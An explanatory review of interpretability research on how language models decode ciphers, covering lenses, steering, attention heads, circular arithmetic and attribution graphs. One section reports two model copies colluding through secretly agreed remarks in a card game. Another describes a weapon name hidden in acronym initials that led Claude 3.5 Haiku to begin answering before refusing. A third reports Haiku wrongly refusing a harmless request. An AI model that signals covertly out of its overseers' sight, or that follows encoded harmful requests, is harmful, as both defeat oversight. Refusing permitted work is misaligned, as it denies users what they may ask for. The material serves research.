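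The English word also appeared late when the models were reading. When Gemma translated a base64 word, English words first appeared at layer 37 of 42, and the correct one at layer 40. Gross and colleagues report similar behaviour in the other models. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that readouts tend to converge on the final answer in the later layers whatever the task. The English word's late appearance may therefore show when the model settled on its answer, and the decoding could have happened well before that.

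### Are ciphers handled like foreign languages?

Researchers had already seen English in the middle layers of models working in other languages. Gross and colleagues cite *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which found that models trained mainly on English use English as an intermediate step in translation. They also cite *Do Multilingual LLMs Think in English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025), which found representations close to English before the model produced the target language. Fang and Marks also compare their ROT13 model to models working in other languages.

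The parallel with translation is fairly convincing when the model is writing encoded text. In both cases the model arrives at a meaning, represents it in a form that can be read as English through the lens, and converts it to the required form near the end of the network. Transliteration may be a closer parallel, because it keeps the word and changes only the characters. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, found that pieces of words in Roman letters were readable in the last ten layers.

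But the middle layers may represent meanings rather than specifically English words. The lens maps every activation to tokens in the model's vocabulary, and in a model trained mostly on English, the token nearest to a concept will usually be English. The Chinese word for "so" in the ROT13 model's readout is consistent with this explanation.

The comparison also doesn't explain how the model gets from the word to the code. Nothing in the letters of "water" leads to the French word "eau", so a model has to learn the pair. "Water" and "jngre" are related by a rule, but a model could have learned them as a pair too. Whether the model applied the rule or recalled the pair, "water" would appear in the middle layers and "jngre" at the end.

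Gross and colleagues tried to test the connection by steering. They paired instructions and answers in ROT13 with the English originals and computed a vector from the difference in Llama's activations. They added this vector at layers 7 to 14 while the model answered 110 prompts. Ten were requests for a word matching a definition, 50 were ordinary questions, and 50 were requests for an answer in a code. GPT-4o then identified the language of each reply.

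Llama 3.1 8B often wrote in other human languages, many of them rare in its training data, rather than in ROT13, which the vector should have produced if it represented ROT13. Depending on the vector's strength, Swahili, Welsh, Somali, Lithuanian and Yiddish each appeared several times, Khmer three times, and Gujarati and Esperanto once each. None of these is among the eight languages Meta officially supports in this model. Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller related model, showed the same effect more weakly.

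In a separate analysis, the team averaged the models' embeddings of 45 prompts for each of 16 languages and ten codes. The codes clustered together. A few languages, including Amharic and Kalaallisut (Greenlandic), were closer to the codes than German or French were.

This leads Gross and colleagues to suggest that ciphers and less common languages share internal structure. It is at least as likely that the model produces other languages because it has been pushed away from English and can't write ROT13 reliably. The vector is the difference between ciphertext and English, so adding it pushes the model away from English as well as towards ciphertext, and Llama 3.1 8B got no ROT13 answers right in the writing test. The clustering could also reflect tokenization rather than shared structure, because both ciphertext and rare languages break up into many short tokens.

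The paper lacks two obvious controls: a vector made from random letters and English, and random vectors of the same size. The method also failed on the other two models, Qwen and Gemma. It had no effect below a strength of 20, and above that the models mostly produced random text.

In a follow-up test with vectors built from rot-7 and rot-21 text, Llama 3.2 3B mostly answered the definition and cipher prompts in ROT13, with some English. The vectors apparently indicated a cipher without specifying the shift, so the model defaulted to the cipher it had seen most often. This agrees with the behavioural evidence on frequency. It also suggests that the model represents the presence of a cipher separately from the shift k, if it represents k at all.

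### How much does the layer number mean?

The layer at which a word becomes readable depends heavily on the tool used to read it. The logit lens decodes every layer as if it used the same format as the final layer, which is less accurate for earlier layers.

A tuned lens corrects for the difference with a trained adjustment at each layer. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) compared it with the plain logit lens on a model completing "the best of times" with "worst". The steps leading to "worst" were readable from layer 3 with the tuned lens, but only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, which showed what looked like noise at earlier layers.

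Tuned lenses have a weakness of their own. Their training teaches them to predict the model's output, so they may report the answer before the model has worked it out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's 2026 study of what models hold ready to say, found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead in this way and miss the intermediate steps. The study introduces an alternative, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the activations would alter the final layer at the same position and at later ones, and averages the result over a thousand prompts. If h is an activation, W is the output step and J is that average effect, then, leaving out a scaling step:

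logit lens scores = W × h

Jacobian lens scores = W × J × h

The Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers, but in earlier layers the Jacobian lens shows readable words that the logit lens doesn't. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied an unrelated sentence while silently working out 3² − 2. The Jacobian lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". If a model decodes a letter by arithmetic, this lens might show the numbers in that calculation too.

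Even with this improved lens, the layer at which a word appears can depend on how the lens is calculated. The Alignment Forum post *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the calculation passes backwards through the network, which reduces the build-up of errors. For a prompt about the country where sushi originated, the revised lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the original showed it at layer 14.

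The post also tested misspelled words, the closest these studies come to lightly encoded text. On "aganst", the revised lens had "against" as its top word at layer 4, while the original lens never showed it at that position. A researcher using only the original lens could have concluded that the model did not represent the correct spelling there. The layer-58 peak in the ROT13 model also depends on the lens. It marks where the logit lens recovers the plaintext best, and a different lens might find the plaintext much earlier, as the probes did.

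### Does the model use what the lens finds?

A word may be readable in a layer without affecting the output. *PatchLens* points out that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank first. Neither Fang and Marks nor Gross and colleagues changed the plaintext word inside the network to see whether the output changed accordingly. Their work shows that English words are present while models process code, but not whether the models depend on them.

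The closest thing to such a test involves a secret signal rather than a cipher. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) studied a simulated card game in which one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash signaled the card count to another through innocent-looking remarks. The copies had privately agreed on which remarks meant "negative", "neutral" and "hot".

At the end of the sender's message, the Jacobian lens found words typical of the true count in 41% to 62% of the receiver's hands, depending on the count. It found them in at most 10% of hands for a player without the secret instructions. In some hands, the receiver's readout also contained the word "decode" in several languages.

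They then swapped the receiver's "Negative" and "HOT" directions at every position except the last, where the model gives its answer. Without a swap, the receiver classified 2% of the negative hands as hot. An exact swap raised this to 30%, and a slightly exaggerated swap raised it to 57%. Swapping random pairs of words had no effect.

So the receiver's answer depended on the concepts the lens had found. The code was made of agreed remarks and involved no spelling, so the experiment can't show how a model turns "jngre" into "water". But the same method would work on ROT13. A researcher could let a model read an encoded word, replace the "water" direction with the "table" direction in the middle layers, and ask a question about the word in plain English. If the model then described furniture, the readable plaintext would be part of how it understood the message.

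### Tools that describe activations in sentences

A lens gives a list of tokens, which the researcher still has to interpret. Two newer kinds of tool produce sentences instead. One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) report that these oracles generalise to settings they weren't trained on and match or beat earlier methods at auditing models for hidden behaviour.

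A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in text without being asked a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, which favors text that includes whatever matters in the activation. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

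No known test applies either tool to ciphertext or base64. The closest case involves natural languages. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and that language appeared in the autoencoder's descriptions well before the model wrote any of it.

A cipher test with these tools would be difficult to interpret because the part that writes the descriptions is a language model and may be able to decode ROT13 itself. If an activation held only the ciphertext, the describing model could decode it and output the English, and the researcher would wrongly credit the model under study for the decoding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn in general terms that the describing model could make inferences beyond what the activation contains.

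A related objection is that the describer may only be reconstructing the input text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) answers this for one case by testing three versions of the same model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word. The describer produced three different answers for identical text, so it must have used the activations.

A cipher version of that control could give the same ciphertext to two models, only one of which can decode it. If the describer reports the plaintext for both models, it is doing the decoding itself.

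Accuracy is another difficulty. The descriptions in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study usually got the theme right but often invented details, such as a historical source that was not in the text. Such errors are tolerable when the aim is to find out what a model is considering, but showing that it has decoded "chanted" and not "changed" requires a description that gets the exact word right. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so checking for such repetition would help more with a long message than with a single word.

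Further training may not fix this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that scores on their auditing tests rose early in training, but that longer training could lower some of them. They also reduced the number of false claims and extended the method to read several layers and positions at once. This extension could help with ciphers, where the letters of one word are usually spread over several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained autoencoders for some open models, so other researchers could now run the experiment on a model that can read ROT13.

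## How could a network shift a letter?

Finding "stay" in a late layer doesn't explain how the network decoded "fgnl". A model that decodes by rule has to spell out the tokens, find out which shift applies, move each letter back by that amount, and reassemble the letters into a word. Tests on ordinary text show that models can do the first and last steps. The evidence about how they could do the middle two comes mostly from related tasks, such as naming the month six months after August, and from small networks built for ciphers.

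### A letter table in an attention head

An attention head multiplies whatever it reads by a fixed matrix, and that matrix could hold a letter table. If each letter has its own direction in the model's activations, at right angles to the others, there is a matrix W such that, for all 26 letters,

W × (direction of ciphertext letter i) = (output direction of letter i − k, mod 26)

A vector with thousands of numbers has room for a separate direction for each of the 26 letters, so a matrix can apply ROT13, Atbash or any other fixed letter substitution, though each would need a different matrix. *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* similarly suggests that a single attention head could shift letters once the model has represented a token's spelling.

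In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that do something close to shifting a letter. They turn an item in an ordered list into the next one, such as Monday into Tuesday or A into B. The team found these heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters (learned numbers).

To test a head, the researchers run a token's embedding through the model's first feed-forward layer, multiply the result by the head's matrix, and apply the model's output step. For "Monday", the head passes if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. The head's successor score is the share of tokens it passes on, across eight lists: numbers up to 200, number words, ordinals ("first", "second"), days, months, the short forms of days and of months, and the letters A to Z. A head counts as a successor head if it passes on more than half of the tokens.

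On letters, a successor head carries out rot-1 encoding by mapping each letter to the next. Gould and colleagues gave Z no successor, however, so their test doesn't show whether any head wraps around from Z to A, as the cipher requires. The test also uses single-letter tokens, so the model doesn't have to work out which letters a longer token contains, and it measures what a head would output if it attended only to that token.

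GPT-4's scores suggest that it didn't use a head like this for ciphers. Undoing rot-25 means moving each letter one place forward, which is what a successor head does. If GPT-4 had relied on successor heads, rot-25 should have been one of its easiest shifts. But when it answered immediately, it failed on rot-25 and did well on rot-1, which is undone by moving each letter one place back.

Larger shifts would need either a chain of such heads in successive layers (13 for ROT13) or a head with its own table for that shift. With a small change, the successor score could be used to search for a ROT13 table. A head would pass the test for "A" if it scored "N" above every other letter. Gould and colleagues did not run this search, so the evidence for a letter table in an attention head is limited to moving one place forward and doesn't include any cipher.

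Even if one model had a ROT13 head, other models might decode ROT13 differently. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. The test included 118 short sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers, but no letters. Xu replaced the output of selected heads with its average and measured how much accuracy fell.

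Replacing the five heads that attended most to their own position reduced performance by 81 percentage points in OLMo 1B and 38 in Pythia 1B, but only 2 in OLMoE, which sends each token through a few of its 64 sub-networks. In OLMoE, the heads that attended to the previous token mattered most. Replacing random heads from the same layers also reduced performance by an average of 58 points in OLMo and 21 in Pythia, with wide variation, which makes the contrast less sharp.

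This is compatible with the earlier finding. Xu chose heads by which tokens they attend to, whereas Gould and colleagues chose them by what they output, so successor heads could be common even if the components around them vary between models. For ciphers, this variation means that tracing ROT13 in one model might not help much in locating it in another.

### Addition on circles

A network could treat letters as numbers and add the shift, instead of looking each letter up. The best evidence for this kind of mechanism comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The paper found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in one forward pass.

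The model stores each number as a set of positions on circles. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at the point

(cos(2πn / T), sin(2πn / T))

and goes once around each time n increases by T. Llama uses periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account from the company where several of the researchers work, gives the example of 17, which sits at 1 on the circle of 2, at 2 on the circle of 5 and at 7 on the circle of 10. The large circles give a rough value and the small ones sharpen it. The circle of 2, for instance, separates 17 from 16 and 18, which are close neighbours on the circle of 100.

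Adding two numbers then means adding their angles on every circle at once. This takes multiplication, as the school formula shows:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

Each of Llama's feed-forward neurons takes two readings of its input and multiplies them. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, that do the addition in all the tasks they studied. These neurons fall into groups, one for each circle. For questions about hours, days and months, about 17 of the 28 take one reading from the starting point and the other from the number to be added.

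Silencing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other feed-forward neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%.

The most direct evidence comes from copying a result from one prompt into another. The researchers copied the part of the activations that held the answer to "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then tended to output 14, and the copied activations never made it more likely to name a month. It sometimes output 114, perhaps because questions about months never need the hundreds place. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February".

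These tests show that the sum exists as a number and that the model uses it, but not that the circles are the whole mechanism. The researchers could change the answer by setting the circles to a different sum, but they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire describes the account as compelling but incomplete.

The model often added correctly but then failed to convert the sum into an answer. For offsets within one cycle, it answered 82% of questions about months correctly, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours, and most of its errors were on questions that ran past the end of the cycle. For example, it usually got "twenty months after October" wrong. But when Feucht and colleagues copied the activations from months questions the model had answered wrongly into an addition prompt, the model gave the right sum (30 for the October example) 63% of the time. They did not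 study how the model converts a sum into a month.

### The same sum with letters

To decode the ROT13 letter s in this way, a model would start with its position, 18, counting A as 0. Adding 13 undoes ROT13 as well as subtracting 13 does. Each circle handles its own small sum:

| Circle | s (18) | Shift (13) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Period 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Period 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
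| Period 100 | 18 | 13 | 31 |

Together the circles represent 31. The model must then convert 31 to f, since 31 − 26 = 5, just as it converts 14 to February.

Nobody has shown Llama shifting letters this way. Feucht and colleagues did not test letters or backward questions such as "what month is four months before July?" Backward questions matter because decoding any shift cipher except ROT13 requires subtracting k, or knowing to add 26 − k instead. The circular adder has therefore been observed for hours, days, months and plain sums, but its use in ciphers is still a hypothesis.

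Models seem to store a letter's place in the alphabet in the same form as other positions, which is one reason to take the hypothesis seriously. Gould and colleagues trained a probe to predict a number's last digit from Pythia-1.4B's representation of it. The probe also gave the right answer for 94 of 102 items from other lists, including the alphabet. The researchers then split a token's representation into a position and a type. Combining the position from the Roman numeral "VI" with the type from "A" produced "F", the sixth letter. An adder that works on positions could therefore, in principle, take letters as input.

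But Llama 3.1 8B has the adder and still got no shift ciphers right in the tests by Gross and colleagues, so the adder alone is not enough. The letters inside a longer token may never reach layer 18 as positions in the alphabet, or the model may have no way to turn a sum of 31 into f. It also did badly when Feucht and colleagues gave it explicit sums modulo 7, 12 and 24.

If a network represented the letters on a circle with a period of 26, it would not need the conversion, because moving past Z would lead back to A. It could undo rot-k by rotating back k/26 of a full turn. For ROT13 that would be half a turn, which only flips the sign of both coordinates and is about the simplest operation a network can do. Small transformers trained only on modular addition do use circles like this. But Llama represents the names of months on a 12-month circle and does not use that circle for its sums,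 so a general model may not use a 26-letter circle for ciphers either.

An adder could also make errors that look like counting errors. If the model subtracts k and often fails when the result runs past the start of the alphabet, it will have trouble with k of the 26 letters, which is one letter for rot-1 and 12 for rot-12. Its accuracy would fall as the shift grew, as GPT-4's did when it wrote out each letter. If it could also add 26 − k when that was smaller than k, its accuracy would recover towards rot-25.

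Sorting the errors by letter would help separate the two explanations. In rot-3, an adder with this weakness would fail mainly on a, b and c, which decode to x, y and z. A model that counted back three places would take three steps for every letter. The boundary between arithmetic and lookup is less clear, because attribution graphs of addition show features that behave like small tables of sums.

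### Working out an unknown shift

When the prompt doesn't give the shift k, the model has to infer it from the ciphertext. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this for small Unicode offsets without writing any steps. How Claude did this is unknown, but there is a simple way for a transformer to do it.

Callum McDougall, who sets puzzles for people learning interpretability, trained a small transformer to identify the shift used in a shift-cipher text. The model has two attention layers with two heads each and reads one character at a time. Wilhelm's *LLM Foundations (early book draft)* gives a solution to the same problem that uses only one attention layer, with weights chosen by hand instead of trained.

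The solution relies on letter frequencies. In English, e makes up about 12.7% of letters and z less than 0.1%. A shift moves this whole pattern along the alphabet without changing its shape. Let f be the list of letter frequencies in the ciphertext, and let pᵣ be the list for English after a shift of r. The best candidate is the shift with the smallest squared error:

|f − pᵣ|² = |f|² + |pᵣ|² − 2 × (f · pᵣ)

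The first two terms are the same for every candidate, the second because each pᵣ contains the same 26 numbers in a rotated order. So the shift with the smallest error is the one with the largest f · pᵣ, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists.

Each part of the transformer does one piece of this calculation. The embedding turns each character into a list with a 1 in that character's position and zeros elsewhere. The attention head averages these lists with equal weight, which produces f. The output step has the 26 rotated English tables as its weights, so its scores are the values of f · pᵣ.

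Letter frequencies can be enough to identify the shift from only three letters. The ciphertext "wkh" is "the" in rot-3. With the frequencies Wilhelm uses, a shift of 3 scores 0.093, the average frequency of t, h and e. The next best shift, 18, gives "esp" and scores 0.070. The method works less well on most other short texts, but it becomes more reliable as a message gets longer. If the plaintext were random letters, it would have no basis for choosing a shift.

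Wilhelm built this network rather than training it, so it shows that a transformer can find the shift in one layer, but not that McDougall's trained model does it this way. In one version of the puzzle, the text consists only of common three-letter words, so a trained network could recognise encoded words instead of counting letters. A large language model could do the same with ROT13, where "the" always becomes "gur". To use letter counts, it would first have to work out which letters its tokens contain, whereas McDougall's model receives the letters directly.

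A network that has found the shift still has to decode the text. Wilhelm's network outputs the number 3 but has no mechanism for turning "wkh" into "the".

### A network trained only on ciphers

*ALICE* covers both parts of the task for a harder cipher, the substitution cipher, which can replace the alphabet with any rearrangement of itself. That gives 26! possible keys (about 4 × 10²⁶) instead of a shift cipher's 25, and the network has to infer the key from the text.

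The main version of ALICE is a transformer with 12 layers and 85 million parameters. It reads the whole ciphertext at once and outputs all the plaintext in a single pass. The researchers trained it from scratch on quotations, encrypting each example with a new random key. Its tokens are single characters, so it doesn't have to learn which letters each token contains.

Before the output step, the network averages the vectors for all occurrences of each ciphertext letter, so that a given letter always decodes the same way. It can still decode two different letters as the same one, which a substitution cipher doesn't allow. In one example, the standard version decoded both M and Z as U.

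A second version rules this out with a bijective output layer, which forces a one-to-one match between ciphertext and plaintext letters. The layer makes a square table of scores for every possible pairing and converts the scores to positive numbers. It then divides each row by its total, then each column by its total, and repeats these steps to bring every row and column total closer to 1. During training, the network uses this soft table with some added noise, because a hard choice would block the learning signal. Afterwards it picks the best one-to-one match, and the researchers can read the key directly from the table.

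On texts shorter than 128 characters, the standard version got 1.09% of characters wrong and the bijective version 1.27%, compared with 7.68% for the best earlier method. On longer texts, both versions got 0.06% wrong. These rates include spaces and punctuation, which the cipher leaves unchanged. Texts under about 30 characters often had five or more errors, as expected, since several keys can turn such a short text into plausible English.

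A network that saw 1,500 different keys in training could solve new ciphers well, while one that saw 1,000 in the same amount of training could not. The networks that failed to generalise reached low training error faster than the others, which suggests they had memorised their keys.

This may partly explain why GPT-4 was so uneven on shift ciphers. Web text has many examples of only three shifts, and a network can learn three tables more easily than a general rule. The comparison with ALICE is loose, because GPT-4 was given the shift and ALICE had to find its key. The threshold of 1,500 random keys also can't be used to estimate how many shifts a model would need to see before it learned to subtract.

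The researchers found that letters emerge before words in ALICE's layers by comparing counts of runs of one to eight letters in the probes' output and the plaintext. The single-letter counts match early, which shows that the network has picked up English letter frequencies. It may not have decoded many letters correctly by then, because the output can have the right proportion of each letter and still put them in the wrong places. The error rate of the layer-by-layer outputs is a better measure of progress, and it fell gradually through the network.

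A fixed table in an attention head would hold only one code, but ALICE makes a new table for each text. Letting each letter's embedding change with the text too made no significant difference, though the researchers had expected it might help, since A stands for something different under every key. Ordinary transformer layers with fixed embeddings were enough to work out what each letter meant in context.

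### Learning a new code from examples

In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) studied whether a general language model can also build a table from its context. They swapped whole tokens instead of letters, so that "school" might become "apple" wherever it appeared. The swaps were random, so the models could not have memorised them in training.

The models saw 20 solved examples with some of the words swapped, then a new question with swapped words. In the reversible version, each word always had the same replacement. In the irreversible version, each occurrence got a new random replacement, so there was no code to learn. The researchers swapped words only with others of similar frequency and chose examples that contained the swapped words from the question. The gain from having a reversible code, in percentage points of accuracy, was:

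| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, film reviews | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Sentiment, Amazon reviews | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| Choosing a sentence's ending | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The gains are small but fairly consistent on the reviews. With 50 examples, Llama's gain on Amazon reviews rose to 10.1 points. The 70B version of Llama was more accurate overall but did not gain more from the reversible code.

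A model could benefit from a reversible code without decoding it. If "today" replaces "love" in every review, "today" will appear mostly in positive reviews, and the model can learn that link directly. Only Qwen gained much on the sentence-ending task, where this shortcut is less useful because no single word signals the right answer.

Fang and colleagues also applied the logit lens to Llama just before each swapped word. As the model saw more examples of a reversible swap, its deeper layers began to rank the replacement above the original word. They took this as a sign that the model was starting to understand the cipher. But in the reversible version the same replacement recurs in similar contexts, so a model that only repeated earlier replacements would show the same change. Changing the model's representation of "school" and checking the effect on "apple" would be a stronger test.

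The result makes it plausible that a model could learn part of a shift cipher's letter table from its prompt. However, 50 examples barely helped GPT-4o, which suggests that this is hard in practice. Letter codes also face the spelling problem, which swapping whole tokens avoids.

### An experiment to tell them apart

The test would need an open model that can decode several shifts without writing out steps. The prompts should contain single letters, such as a request to decode "s" in ROT13, so that spelling and reassembly play no part. Researchers could then find the layer where the model combines the letter with the shift, as Feucht and colleagues did for months, and copy the result into a plain addition prompt. They could also silence the components that matter for one shift and see what else stops working. The mechanisms predict different outcomes:

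| Mechanism | Result copied into an addition prompt | Shifts absent from training | Silencing the parts used for ROT13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored letter table | No meaningful number | Fail | Other shifts still work |
| Addition on circles | A sum, such as 31 for "s" | Work | Ordinary sums fail too |
| Stepping through the alphabet | No sum; neighbouring letters appear in successive layers | Work for short distances | All shifts suffer, long ones most |

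A useful control would be a random letter substitution, with its table written out in the prompt. Disabling an adder should leave the model able to look letters up in the table. If disabling it instead damaged the model's general ability to handle letters, the model would do worse on both the shift cipher and the lookup.

Llama 3.1 8B is too weak at ciphers to use as it is, and a larger open model may know only the common shifts. Researchers could fine-tune a model on some shifts and test it on others, although this might create a mechanism that ordinary training doesn't. If a model trained on rot-3 and rot-5 could also decode rot-4, and silencing its addition neurons removed both that ability and ordinary addition, the model would be decoding by arithmetic.

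## What do attribution graphs show about decoding?

The experiments proposed above all test a mechanism that somebody has already guessed, but a researcher can build an attribution graph without a guess. The graph maps how features influenced each other on one prompt, so a researcher could in principle enter "fgnl" and look for the step where f becomes s.

Nobody appears to have published an attribution graph for a prompt encoded in ROT13, another shift cipher or base64. The closest published cases are three prompts in which a model had to assemble a word from single letters. These prompts already contain the letters of the answer, so they don't involve a cipher, but the model still has to spell and assemble the word, as it would when decoding one.

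### Building a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which they developed at Anthropic. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers train a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks, called a cross-layer transcoder. It receives the same input as those networks and learns to produce the same output, using features of which only a few are active at a time. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reads the activations at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

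features at layer n = JumpReLU(encoder × activations at layer n)

imitated output at layer n = sum over layers m ≤ n of (decoder from m to n × features at layer m)

JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its score passes a threshold. Training reduces the squared difference between the imitated output and the real one, and penalizes having many active features.

The imitation is imperfect. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, about 235 of them active on a typical token, and a reconstruction error of about 22%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the researchers ran the substitute on its own, and it chose the same next token as the real model only half the time. (They used prompts on which the real model was right but not very confident.)

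To trace a particular prompt, they add the missing part of each output back in as an "error node", which has no explanation attached. They also freeze the attention patterns, which means fixing how much each position draws on each earlier one at the values from the real run. The substitute then reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, and the influences between features become simple sums:

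score of feature t = sum over earlier nodes s of (activation of s × weight from s to t)

Each term in the sum is one edge of the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They make all the edge weights positive and scale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If A is the table of these weights, the total influence of one node on another, along paths of any length, is an entry in

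B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Researchers prune an attribution graph to the nodes with the most influence on the output. Default pruning reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then label the remaining features and group those with the same role by hand.

The graph is only a hypothesis until it is tested, because the substitute model might compute the same output differently from the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. The graph's influence scores correlated fairly well with the measured effects of removing features (rank correlation 0.72), but its predictions were much less accurate many layers after the change.

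Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

### Spelling an acronym

In the acronym case, the 18-layer model was given an invented four-word name followed by the first letter of its acronym. It correctly output the other three letters, DAG, as a single token.

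The graph has a separate path for each of the three letters. The path for D starts with three features on the word "Digital", which respond to the word in different cases and contexts. All three features influence the same later features, because only the word's first letter matters here. Attention carries the information to the final position, where other features each promote a letter in a particular place, such as A in the second place. These activate features for "DA" and for the whole token "DAG".

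When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a word, the features for its initial became weaker. Suppressing the features for either the word beginning with D or the one beginning with A weakened the "DA" features. The network combined the initials in its last third, from layer 13 onwards.

A model that decodes "fgnl" letter by letter would need something similar at the end, with s in the first place, t in the second and so on, feeding a feature for "stay". But decoding a cipher requires every letter in order, while an acronym uses only first letters, which were also the easiest for Hiraoka and Inui's probes to recover from a token's embedding.

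Features for other letters exist, but they can be imprecise. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report features in open models for properties such as "contains the letter i". To find a rhyme for "bent", the models appeared to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es". The reviewers can't tell whether the models rely on such rough clues or whether the transcoder has split one precise feature into several. A model could not decode "xcbrouw" from rough clues, though they might be enough to find a rhyme.

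### Writing a word without recognising it

Lindsey and colleagues hid the name of a weapon in the initials of an unrelated phrase, then asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to join the initials and immediately explain how to make what they spelled. Haiku refused the same request when it was in plain words. In the hidden version, it wrote the word and began to answer, but stopped at the start of the next sentence.

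The graph suggests that Haiku did not recognise the word until it had written it, as Lindsey and colleagues conclude. For each word in the phrase, features for that word combined with features for taking initials to promote one letter. These influences added up at the output to favour the right spelling, but no feature for the weapon itself contributed.

The absence of a feature is usually weak evidence, because the transcoder may not have learned one for the concept. The same researchers found features for planned rhyme words in only about half the poems they studied, and could not tell whether Haiku had not planned a rhyme in the others or the transcoder had missed the plan. Here, though, the transcoder did have features for the weapon, since they were active on the plain request. Haiku's spelling also supports the conclusion. It had about a 10% chance of getting the end of the word wrong,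 for example by adding a letter. A model that had recognised such a common word would be unlikely to misspell it, but one adding up separate letters easily could.

Even after writing the word, Haiku did not fully connect it with the request. When the request was made plainly, features for making the weapon were strongly active. When it was hidden, those features were not active on the word itself, and they reached about 80% of their plain-request level only when Haiku restated the request in its answer. When the researchers activated one of these features on the written word, Haiku could refuse immediately. Boosting more general features for the word raised the chance of a refusal to only 6%.

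So Haiku first spelled the word, then represented its meaning, and only then connected it with the instruction to make the thing it named.

### Recognising a word from its letters

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), a set of preliminary notes, describes a variant in which the same word appeared as four capital letters separated by spaces. This time Haiku joined the letters as it read. Features for the word and for weapons were active before it wrote anything, and it refused immediately.

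The graph contained no important features for making the weapon, which implied that the verb in the request hardly mattered. The researchers replaced the verb to make the request harmless, and Haiku still refused, wrongly describing it as a request about creating weapons. But when they traced the refusal back, they mostly reached error nodes, so the graph didn't explain why the spaced letters had this effect.

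The order of the text may explain why Haiku recognised the word in one case but not the other. In both prompts the letters came before the instruction to join them, and attention only draws on earlier text, so the instruction couldn't affect how Haiku processed the letters. Nothing in the unrelated phrase indicated that its initials mattered. Spaced letters, however, suggest a word even without an instruction, and models readily reassemble ordinary text split into single characters.

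If that is right, the position of the instruction should matter for ciphers too. A model could decode the ciphertext as it reads it if "the following is in ROT13" comes first, but might be able to decode it only while writing the answer if the instruction comes afterwards. An experimenter could test this by asking questions about the message's content with the instruction in each position, and using a probe to check for the plaintext's meaning at the ciphertext positions.

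The difference between writing and recognising a word might also help explain why models in *All Code, No Thought* could often translate a cipher accurately but reasoned badly in it. A model that assembled the plaintext only at the output could translate, but would have no decoded meaning to reason with beforehand. This is speculation, and the ROT13 model that Fang and Marks trained doesn't fit it well, because its activations on an encoded name resembled those on the plain name.

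### Has anyone traced a cipher?

Fang and Marks studied ciphers without using attribution graphs, as did Gross and colleagues, who call the subject largely understudied. Anyone can generate an attribution graph for a prompt on Neuronpedia, and users had made over 7,000 by the time of the joint review. Some of those may be for prompts that contain encoded text, but there is no known published analysis of one.

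One obstacle is that the three models supported by Circuit Tracer, an open graph-tracing tool, are probably too weak at ciphers. The first two have about one and two billion parameters, and the third, added later, has four billion. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which is larger, failed at every shift cipher in Gross and colleagues' writing test. Qwen 3 8B would be a better subject because it managed some of them, so a researcher could trace its correct answers and compare them with its mistakes.

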